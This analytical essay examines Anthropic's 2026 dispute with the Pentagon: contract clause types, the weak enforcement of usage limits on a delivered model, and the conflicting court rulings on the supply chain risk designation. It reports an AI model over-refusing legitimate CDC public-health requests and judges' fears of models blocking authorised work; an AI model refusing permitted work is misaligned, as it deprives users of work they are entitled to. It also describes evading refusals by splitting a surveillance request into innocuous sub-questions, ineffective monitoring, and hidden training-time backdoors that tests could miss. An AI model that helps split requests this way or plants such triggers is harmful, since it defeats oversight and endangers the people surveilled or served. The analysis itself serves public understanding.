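A contract can forbid a use outright, as Anthropic's two restrictions did. It can also lock in today's rules, for example by requiring the Pentagon to follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood on 25 January 2023. Or it can allow "any lawful use", so that its limits change with the law. The three may look similar at signing, but they have different results later.

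| Clause | The Pentagon drops senior review of autonomous weapons | An agency profiles Americans from purchased data | Congress bans such purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the use | The supplier's model still can't control them | Breaks the contract | The law and the contract both forbid it |
| Restates today's rules | The contract still requires the review | Probably allowed | The new law forbids it, though the contract doesn't |
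| Follows the law | No review needed | Probably allowed | Breaks the law and the contract |

It can be hard to tell from a clause's wording which kind it is. Trump's memorandum says agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which still allows any surveillance that is lawful and authorised. A reference to a Pentagon policy can also mislead if the contract doesn't specify the policy's date, because the department can then change its obligations by changing the policy. Rozenshtein raised this possibility about OpenAI's deal.

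An "any lawful use" clause spares the Pentagon from interpreting a company's private definitions, and if Congress tightens the law, the contract tightens with it. This fits Michael's view that elected officials should make the rules. But Congress did not write many of the rules that matter here, so the customer would often be setting its own limits. A deputy secretary signed Directive 3000.09, a president issued Executive Order 12333, the Pentagon wrote its own manual on collecting information, and agency lawyers decided how to read *Carpenter*.

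A clause that restates today's rules would prevent some of that. It could be stronger if it held the Pentagon to the stricter of the rules in force at signing and those in force later. Any limits Congress added would then apply, and the department could not escape the old ones by rewriting its own policies. But this would not have satisfied Anthropic, because the rules in early 2026 already left room for both of the uses it wanted to exclude.

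## Whether a supplier can enforce limits on a model it has delivered

Even a clause that forbids a use outright works only if the customer obeys it or the supplier can detect a breach and respond. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it had no technical way to make the Pentagon comply. The government produced no evidence to the contrary, so the court treated it as undisputed that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read what military users asked Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

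Anthropic's lack of access to the delivered model helped its case, since it could not sabotage the model during a battle. But it also means that the two restrictions Anthropic risked so much to keep had always depended largely on the Pentagon keeping its word.

Most of the technical evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an interest in the outcome, but the government never rebutted his sworn account of Anthropic's access, and its lawyers relied on his description of how the Pentagon tests new models. The table shows how a supplier's means of enforcement applied to Claude Gov.

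| Means | Who operates it | What Anthropic can see | What Anthropic can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The Pentagon and its contractors, by keeping to them | Only what others tell it | Nothing directly, though it can complain or sue |
| Trained refusals | Anthropic trains them in before delivery | Nothing, unless a user reports a refusal | Requests that the model recognises as harmful |
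| Real-time monitoring | Software running alongside the model | Nothing, not even the risk scores | Nothing |
| Updates | Anthropic trains a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it | Whatever feedback the Pentagon gives | Some uses of the new model, but none of the old one |
| Withdrawal of service | Anthropic, by ending its agreements | Only what others tell it | Future models and technical help, but not a model already running |

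### Promises that nobody inspects

The firms that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to the usage policy, and Michael's memo refers to Anthropic's contract "with our Prime contractor". So if an officer used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have to complain first to a partner such as Palantir. That partner would not have decided to use Claude that way, and it would have good commercial reasons not to antagonise the Pentagon.

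Anthropic would also have to learn of the breach. Software companies often reserve the right to audit their customers, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to show a supplier what its analysts are looking into. The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could instead have checked the records and told Anthropic only whether a breach had occurred.

A promise that nobody checks still has some force. Government lawyers read contracts, and most officers will obey an instruction not to use Claude for a certain job. Michael spent three months trying to remove the last two restrictions, which he would have had little reason to do if the Pentagon felt free to ignore them. But the promise would be weakest in one of the cases that worried Amodei most, a government secretly monitoring its own population.

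### What trained refusals can stop

Because trained refusals are part of the model, they work even where Anthropic can't see how the model is used. The company trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants. Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. Claude Gov, which refuses less, is probably one of them. Anthropic also warns that any model may not behave as the document describes.

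A model can refuse legitimate requests, as the commercial Claude did in 2025 with prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The court record doesn't show what the prompts were about, but public health staff have to ask about dangerous germs, and a cautious model may not distinguish their questions from those of someone planning an attack. Ramasamy said that Anthropic acted promptly once it knew. But an email sent to Michael during the contract talks, no earlier than December, described the problem as only "almost resolved".

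Government lawyers brought up this incident repeatedly. Judge Lin gave it little weight because nothing in the record suggested that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently. The appeals court in Washington took refusals more seriously. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

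Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, Defense News reported. The concern is reasonable, because a developer's good intentions do not help a user whose legitimate request the model refuses. A refusal is much less drastic than a shutdown, because the model can still answer the next question. But in a missile defence system with 90 seconds to respond, one refusal could be just as bad.

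However, refusals are a poor way to enforce Anthropic's two restrictions, because both depend on facts the model may not have. If Claude identifies a vehicle in a drone's video as a missile launcher, it may be unable to tell whether a person will check the answer or the drone will fire on its own. A model writing a profile of one American can't tell whether other copies are writing 50 million more.

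Pentagon officials tended to conflate contract limits with the model's refusals. In February a senior official complained to Axios both about negotiating individual uses with Anthropic and about Claude unexpectedly blocking some applications. An "any lawful use" clause would have ended the negotiations, but Claude would still have refused whatever its training led it to refuse. To change that, the Pentagon needed a different or retrained model. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work, and OpenAI later offered technical safeguards of its own for classified networks.

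### One request on a classified network

Suppose a military intelligence analyst has a tool with Claude Gov built in. The analyst asks the model to search a purchased database of phone locations, find every American who attended any of 40 political protests, and list their home addresses. This would almost certainly breach Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance.

The software does not compare the request with the contract. The agency may have told its staff about the restriction, but if the analyst submits the request anyway, it goes to a government-approved server and never leaves the closed network.

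The model may refuse because the request looks like political repression. It may also comply, since Anthropic trained it to refuse classified work less often. If it refuses, the analyst finds out immediately, but Anthropic does not. The analyst can then split the request into smaller questions that don't mention a protest, first asking which phones were at certain places on certain dates, then where each phone spends the night.

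The monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score. A high score doesn't delay or change the answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Someone in the government might review them, though Judge Lin's ruling doesn't identify anyone who does. On the commercial service, by contrast, the safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

The analyst now has the list, and Anthropic will never know unless someone complains or leaks it. If a newspaper reports this six months later, the company can protest to its partner, sue, or train the next version of Claude to refuse such requests. But the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, so it may well notice the change and keep using the old one.

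### Michael's technical claims in court

In his March memo, on which Hegseth based the designation, Michael described a supplier with far more power. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

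Michael repeated the claim about interference under oath on 17 March, saying it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Ramasamy denied that this was possible. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that he swore Anthropic had no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to make changes. Michael's next sworn statement, on 24 March, discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

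Anthropic repeated its denial to the Washington court in April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. In its final brief there, the company argued that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its case, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*.

Michael's warning about "drift" was also mistaken. He wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. But a delivered model is static, and Anthropic cannot feed it new data or patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. A related weakness is that a static model's knowledge goes out of date as enemies buy new equipment and change their tactics. The remedy is a newer model from the supplier, which would be an odd thing to want if the supplier were a saboteur.

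The claim about hidden backdoors is harder to dismiss, because "backdoor" can mean two things. One is a secret way for Anthropic to get into the Pentagon's systems. The government never explained how this would work, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The other is a behaviour that a developer hides in the model during training. The model might work normally until it meets a particular phrase or date, then start giving bad answers. The government's lawyers eventually settled on this second danger, which they called "model poisoning".

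Tests could miss a backdoor of this kind if nobody tried the trigger. The cloud providers and the Pentagon give each new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The tests should catch a model that refuses too often or performs worse than before, but they offer less protection against a developer who knows how to hide a fault.

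Judge Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would do this. She observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

The judges in Washington focused on the models Anthropic had yet to deliver. At the May hearing, Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the danger lay in the current Claude or in the one the Pentagon would need three months later. He and Judge Neomi Rao also raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the September ruling, Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department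 considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

That fear is more plausible than sabotage, because Anthropic openly trains its values into its models. A future Claude might refuse more military work without anyone at the company intending harm. But the Pentagon is good at finding open refusals in its tests, and it could reject the new model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, similarly argued at the hearing that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

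Only a hidden change would get past the tests, and the Pentagon had suspicions about that but no evidence. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness."

### The Maduro raid and the question to Palantir

Anthropic's inability to see into classified systems also helps explain the quarrel over Venezuela. When American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in January, Claude was already part of Palantir's Maven software, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The retired general Jack Shanahan said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* that an image later circulated showing Claude operating alongside Maven during the raid, and that it prompted Anthropic officials to question Palantir. No published account describes what Claude did, which could have been as routine as summarising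 reports.

A senior administration official gave Axios a more suspicious version in February, saying that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official said the question seemed to imply disapproval "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". In Albergotti's account, the Palantir executive read the question this way and alerted the Pentagon. Michael swore in his 17 March statement that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned "the propriety" of Claude's use in an operation. This was almost certainly the same conversation.

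Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, and that it had not done so with its partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception could cover a question to Palantir. Someone at Anthropic might have asked how well Claude had performed, and a nervous contractor might have taken the question as a protest. But an executive who asks about a raid in which people were shot may also want to know whether the company should be comfortable with it. Without the exact words, we can't tell which explanation is right.

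Anthropic had to ask how its model had been used. If the company could read military prompts, it would not have needed a circulating image and a contractor to find out. The episode therefore supports Ramasamy's account and fits badly with Michael's picture of a supplier that controls the model.

It also shows how hard it is to police a contractual limit. Asking a partner was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out how the military was using Claude. Officials took the question as a sign of disloyalty, and Michael listed it in his memo as a reason the company was a greater risk. That reaction will make suppliers more reluctant to ask.

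Stanciuc reports that the Washington majority described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. If the judges meant the same episode, their description is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, in which he accepted that the contract permitted the use.

### Whether the Pentagon still needed Anthropic's staff

A delivered model keeps working without its developer. If Anthropic ended its agreements, its partners might have a legal duty to switch Claude off, but Anthropic could not switch it off itself. The Pentagon depends more on the company for new models. In January some of Reuters' sources thought it would probably need Anthropic's cooperation because the company's staff would have to retool Claude for military use, and they were right about new models.

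Anthropic probably had less technical leverage over mass surveillance than over autonomous weapons. Surveillance would probably require little change to the model, since Claude Gov already analysed foreign intelligence and could apply the same skills to records about Americans. Its refusals might get in the way, but an analyst could often reword the request. Autonomous weapons, for which Claude was untested, would require far more work, and the Pentagon would struggle to correct the model's failures without the people who built it.

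Anthropic had more leverage over future models. Hegseth wanted new models almost as soon as they came out, and Katsas expected AI to be "totally different" in three months. The Pentagon could keep an old Claude indefinitely, but it would soon be using a worse model than anyone with a commercial subscription. This dependence on new models gave Anthropic its bargaining power and also made possible the Pentagon's fear of a poisoned update.

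The administration evidently expected to need Anthropic's help even to stop using Claude. When Trump ordered agencies to do so, he warned the company to "be helpful during this phase out period" or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Earlier that month, an official had admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

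That advantage would last only until a competitor caught up. Changing suppliers would not end the Pentagon's dependence, because it would still need staff at Google, OpenAI or xAI to train the next version of their models. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, praised Elon Musk for promising that xAI wouldn't "pull the plug" on government systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But Anthropic could not shut off a model already running inside the Pentagon. Musk's promise is only a contract term, and it can't guarantee that xAI's next model will be good.

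## Whether the government may penalise a supplier that refuses

The Pentagon was always free to stop using Claude. Anthropic claimed no right to the work, and Amodei had offered to help the military move to another supplier. The government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", as Lawfare put it. A federal agency can usually end a contract because it no longer wants the product, without alleging that the supplier did anything wrong.

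Within a week, the government had ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic, told military contractors to end all dealings with the company, and declared it a danger to national security under two different laws. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used statute instead. Two courts have reviewed these measures and disagree about whether the government was protecting its systems or punishing a critic.

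### Hegseth's ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives, including the company's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. Heck later described the meeting to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the models were unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

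Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and would also stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

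The government normally uses that Act to put its own orders ahead of a manufacturer's other work. Hegseth never invoked it against Anthropic, so no court had to decide whether the government could use it to force a software company to drop its contract terms or retrain a model.

Amodei called the two threats contradictory, and Judge Lin later agreed. Hegseth's defenders could fairly reply that Claude could be essential and Anthropic a risk at the same time, because the military's dependence on Claude made an untrustworthy supplier dangerous. But if Hegseth feared that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, compelling the company to keep supplying them would have been reckless, since the military would have been relying on an unwilling developer with a fresh grievance. The threats make more sense together as two ways of pressing Anthropic to sign the clause.

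### The orders of 27 February

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using Anthropic's products six months to phase them out.

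A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He went further than Trump by writing that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company making boots for the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon and hosts Claude, would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Yet Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

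Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, blocked access to Claude. State Department officials received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises mortgage companies, announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Over the following days, the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads told its teams to pause any work that used Claude.

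The Pentagon produced its formal justification afterwards. Michael's memo is dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designations on Tuesday, and Anthropic learned of them on Wednesday. Later that week, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contractors' current and future contracts.

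### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made two designations on 3 March because two laws give him overlapping powers. Congress passed what is now Section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion can extend to subcontractors whose products go into those systems, but not to other government agencies or a contractor's unrelated business.

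Section 4713 is newer and broader. It is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the heads of federal agencies act against risks in the information technology they buy. An agency normally has to notify the supplier and consider its response before deciding. If the agency invokes an urgent national security interest, it can act first and hear the supplier later, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

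The two laws also define a supply chain risk differently, and much of the later litigation depends on the wording. Section 3252 concerns the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, plant a harmful function in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary", and its list of harms ends with "otherwise manipulate".

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
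|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| General wording at the end of the list of harms | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems and items bought for them | Information technology more generally |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute doesn't require advance notice, though the Constitution may | Before the decision, or afterwards if the matter is urgent |
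| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Judge Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the two laws have different rules for court challenges (fifth row). A company that an agency excludes under the 2018 Act can petition the Washington appeals court within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 contains no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section before a trial judge in San Francisco, together with the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online. It filed both cases on 9 March.

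The first decisions seemed to conflict. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. Her injunction restored the situation before Trump's post but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

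On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. They also agreed to hear the case quickly. Anthropic said it was "grateful" for the faster schedule and still expected to win, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

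These decisions were compatible because they concerned different designations, and the April order depended mostly on who would suffer more harm during the case. But they left Anthropic in a strange position that spring, because Lin had lifted the blacklisting across the rest of the government while the Pentagon could still exclude the company under the second law.

### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking

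Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She decided the case on summary judgment, without a trial, because neither side disputed the facts that mattered.

Anthropic mainly claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for criticism. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company argued the same principle affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. It had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the second point.

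On the first point, the government's lawyers argued that the case involved a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had also argued in public about how the state should use powerful AI. She cited a Supreme Court decision that treats even a union's pay negotiations with a state government as a matter of great public concern.

Lin found evidence of the motive in the officials' words. Hegseth's post complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern about a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the orders came the day after Amodei's statement. Meanwhile, Michael and Amodei were still exchanging polite emails about contract language. Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet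 deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. Its lawyers said it would have, but Lin was not persuaded, partly because they had also said that the concern about tampering did not depend on the contract. She concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing.

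That is the weakest part of her reasoning. An official might reasonably become suspicious of a supplier because it refused a term, even if signing would not have removed the suspicion. In his memo, Michael also complains about Anthropic's bargaining, citing its restrictive terms and the "approval role" he said it wanted. A judge who had only the memo might conclude that the refusal was the main reason.

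The posts are much harder to explain as a response to a technical risk, which Trump could have dealt with without calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Banning Claude from a housing agency also does nothing to protect a missile system.

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer, because any organisation must be able to part with people who disrupt its work. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply here, because an ordinary customer can take its business elsewhere but can't bar a company from the whole government or order other businesses to shun it. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

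At the hearing, Judge Lin asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin considered it long settled that they could not, because criticism of the government is central to what the First Amendment protects.

### Punishment without warning

The Fifth Amendment usually requires the government to warn people and hear them out before it takes away something they have a legal right to. Harm to reputation doesn't trigger that duty on its own, but it does when combined with a loss of legal status. Lin cited a 1971 Supreme Court case about public notices that named excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had likewise suffered both harms, since the government had officially labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

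Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms. But it had no chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk, and it learned the factual basis for that claim only after it sued. Anthropic (2026) told the Washington court that one determination dated 3 March did not reach the company until 19 March.

Lin thought a warning would have been useful because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's false belief that it had access to deployed models. Officials can act without warning in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. She found that the Pentagon faced no such emergency because it would control when any future version of Claude went into use. Hegseth had also planned to keep using the existing version for up to six months.

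Lin relied heavily on a decision that the Washington appeals court issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", and the court held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before it was listed. It would be odd if the Constitution gave less protection to an American company such as Anthropic. Anthropic evidently saw that the case might help, because the day after the Hesai ruling it wrote to the Washington judges to point them to another decision.

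### Whether Anthropic was an "adversary"

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. Michael had argued in his memo that it did, because it demanded terms that amounted to an "operational veto". Lin read the statute as being about covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had set out its restrictions openly in draft clauses it sent to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 had also described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

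The government's lawyers also argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage after failing to get its way. Lin found nothing to connect stubborn bargaining with a secret plot. She warned that the government's interpretation would let the secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

Thayer's institute, which had supported the Pentagon in court, objected the next day. Thayer agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't make the supplier an adversary, as Section 3252 requires.

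The Pentagon had also skipped several steps meant to prevent misuse of the power. Hegseth was supposed to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such work in a reorganisation, although nobody had changed the regulation.

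The memo was ready one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. Lin inferred from this and the other irregularities that the security rationale was a pretext. She held that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a proper basis in reason or evidence.

### The order to contractors

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and suggested that he could not have meant it literally. Lin replied that contractors had good reason to take it literally, since the department could enforce it by quietly giving their next contract to someone else. Several law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against it.

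Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because the company had barely argued it. She also ruled for a few agencies that had taken no part in carrying out the orders. But she held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the Section 3252 designation set aside. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause because it had obeyed her March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

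### The majority in Washington

The Washington appeals court had a narrower case, because Anthropic had asked it to review only the Pentagon's designation under Section 4713. In early June the company received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider that designation. Later that month the court combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first. On 25 September it denied both by two votes to one.

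Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Rao joined it. Trump appointed both, while Biden appointed Lin. But the first President Bush appointed the dissenter, Judge Henderson, so the judges did not simply divide along party lines.

Katsas reasoned mainly that the defense secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology. He thought Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 Act or the Constitution. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that building Claude further into its systems posed a risk that the Act covers, whether the department or a contractor did the building.

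The support came partly from Claude's past refusals and the fear that Anthropic would build more of them into future models.

This theory fits Section 4713 better than Section 3252. "Any person" includes an American company that means no harm, and "manipulate" can describe shaping a model's behaviour in ways the customer doesn't want. The majority used a dictionary for important parts of its reading, but Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the statute's own words show Congress had different threats in mind.

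Frazier has a good case. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that also contains sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Lawyers normally read a general word at the end of such a list as covering more things of the same kind. Otherwise "manipulate" could cover almost any design choice, such as a lorry maker's decision to fit a speed limiter. But Congress already had the older definition when it wrote the 2018 Act, and it left out the requirement of an "adversary", presumably for a reason.

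The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On free speech, it reasoned that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused contract terms, as suggested by the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), published on the day of the ruling. The court had taken a similar view in April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) identifies the company's refusal as the "impetus" for the determination.

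The majority accepted that urgency allowed the Pentagon to act lawfully without notice. This seems generous, because the Pentagon had given itself six months to remove the product. The best defence is that the urgent task was to keep Claude out of new systems, and that removing it from existing ones during a war would have been dangerous.

### Henderson's dissent and the limits of deference

Henderson did not think Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. (In Clearinghouse's summary, she argues that the company "did fall within" the definition, but a "not" is almost certainly missing.) Bloomberg reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. Her remarks suggest that she would require some evidence of bad intent under Section 4713, much as Lin did under Section 3252. If so, openly declared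 restrictions would not be enough to make a supplier a supply chain risk.

Her argument about the definition is stronger than her argument about the size of the risk. Judges are badly placed to say how much uncertainty a commander should tolerate in a weapons system, and Katsas was right to leave that to the Pentagon. But the meaning of "manipulate" is a legal question, which judges have to decide. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the possibility of unwanted refusals is enough to use the Act against Anthropic, the Pentagon could use it as easily against OpenAI, Google or xAI.

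The Foundation for American Innovation and others, including the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, had argued in a brief that Congress wanted to prevent such broad use, noting that Section 4713 defines the risk in technical terms. The wider Act puts reducing risks and working with industry ahead of outright bans, and an agency can't treat foreign ownership alone as proof of danger. Rozenshtein also filed a brief on Anthropic's side, although he thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI. He could consistently oppose Anthropic's limits as a way of governing the military and still object to penalising the company for insisting on them.

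Just Security had argued that the designation clearly exceeded Hegseth's authority under both laws. Judge Lin agreed about the law before her, but the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about the other. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the September ruling troubling and warns that it leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. CCIA, a technology trade association, was one of the four that supported Anthropic in court.

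### Where the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the statutes. Anthropic may be a "person" who might "manipulate" a system without being "an adversary" likely to "subvert" one. The Washington judges did not revive Trump's order to the whole government or Hegseth's order to contractors, because only Lin had reviewed those.

The courts disagreed about why Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March. Lin found that he was retaliating for public criticism, while the Washington majority found that he was responding to a refused contract term. He could have had both motives, but Lin held that the government had failed to show it would have acted without the criticism. The courts also disagreed about urgency, and about whether the evidence gave the Pentagon any real reason to fear Anthropic. Different legal tests may explain part of this, but they can't easily explain how Hegseth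 could have had a different motive for each designation.

Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's court, including any against her August judgment, go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government's appeal against her March injunction had been on hold there pending the outcome in Washington.

For now, the Section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including any that contractors build. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and contractors may use it in business unrelated to the military. A defence company can have Claude write its advertisements, for example, but can't put Claude into software for the navy. The courts have therefore left the government able to exclude Anthropic from the military supply chain for refusing the government's terms, but have not let it cut the company off from other agencies or from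 contractors' private business.

Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents. The Hesai decision is probably one of those precedents. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American businesses now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

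The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases in eight years is a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few of these requests. But a split panel, a contrary ruling in San Francisco and a law that judges have rarely had to interpret give Anthropic a better chance than most.

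## Whether the refusal changed what the military could do

Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, but it could not control what the Pentagon bought from other companies. A supplier's refusal limits its customer only while the alternatives are unavailable, worse, slow to install or sold on the same conditions. In mid-February 2026, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, so Anthropic's position looked strong. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed with eight other companies to put their technology on those networks "for lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

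### What OpenAI signed

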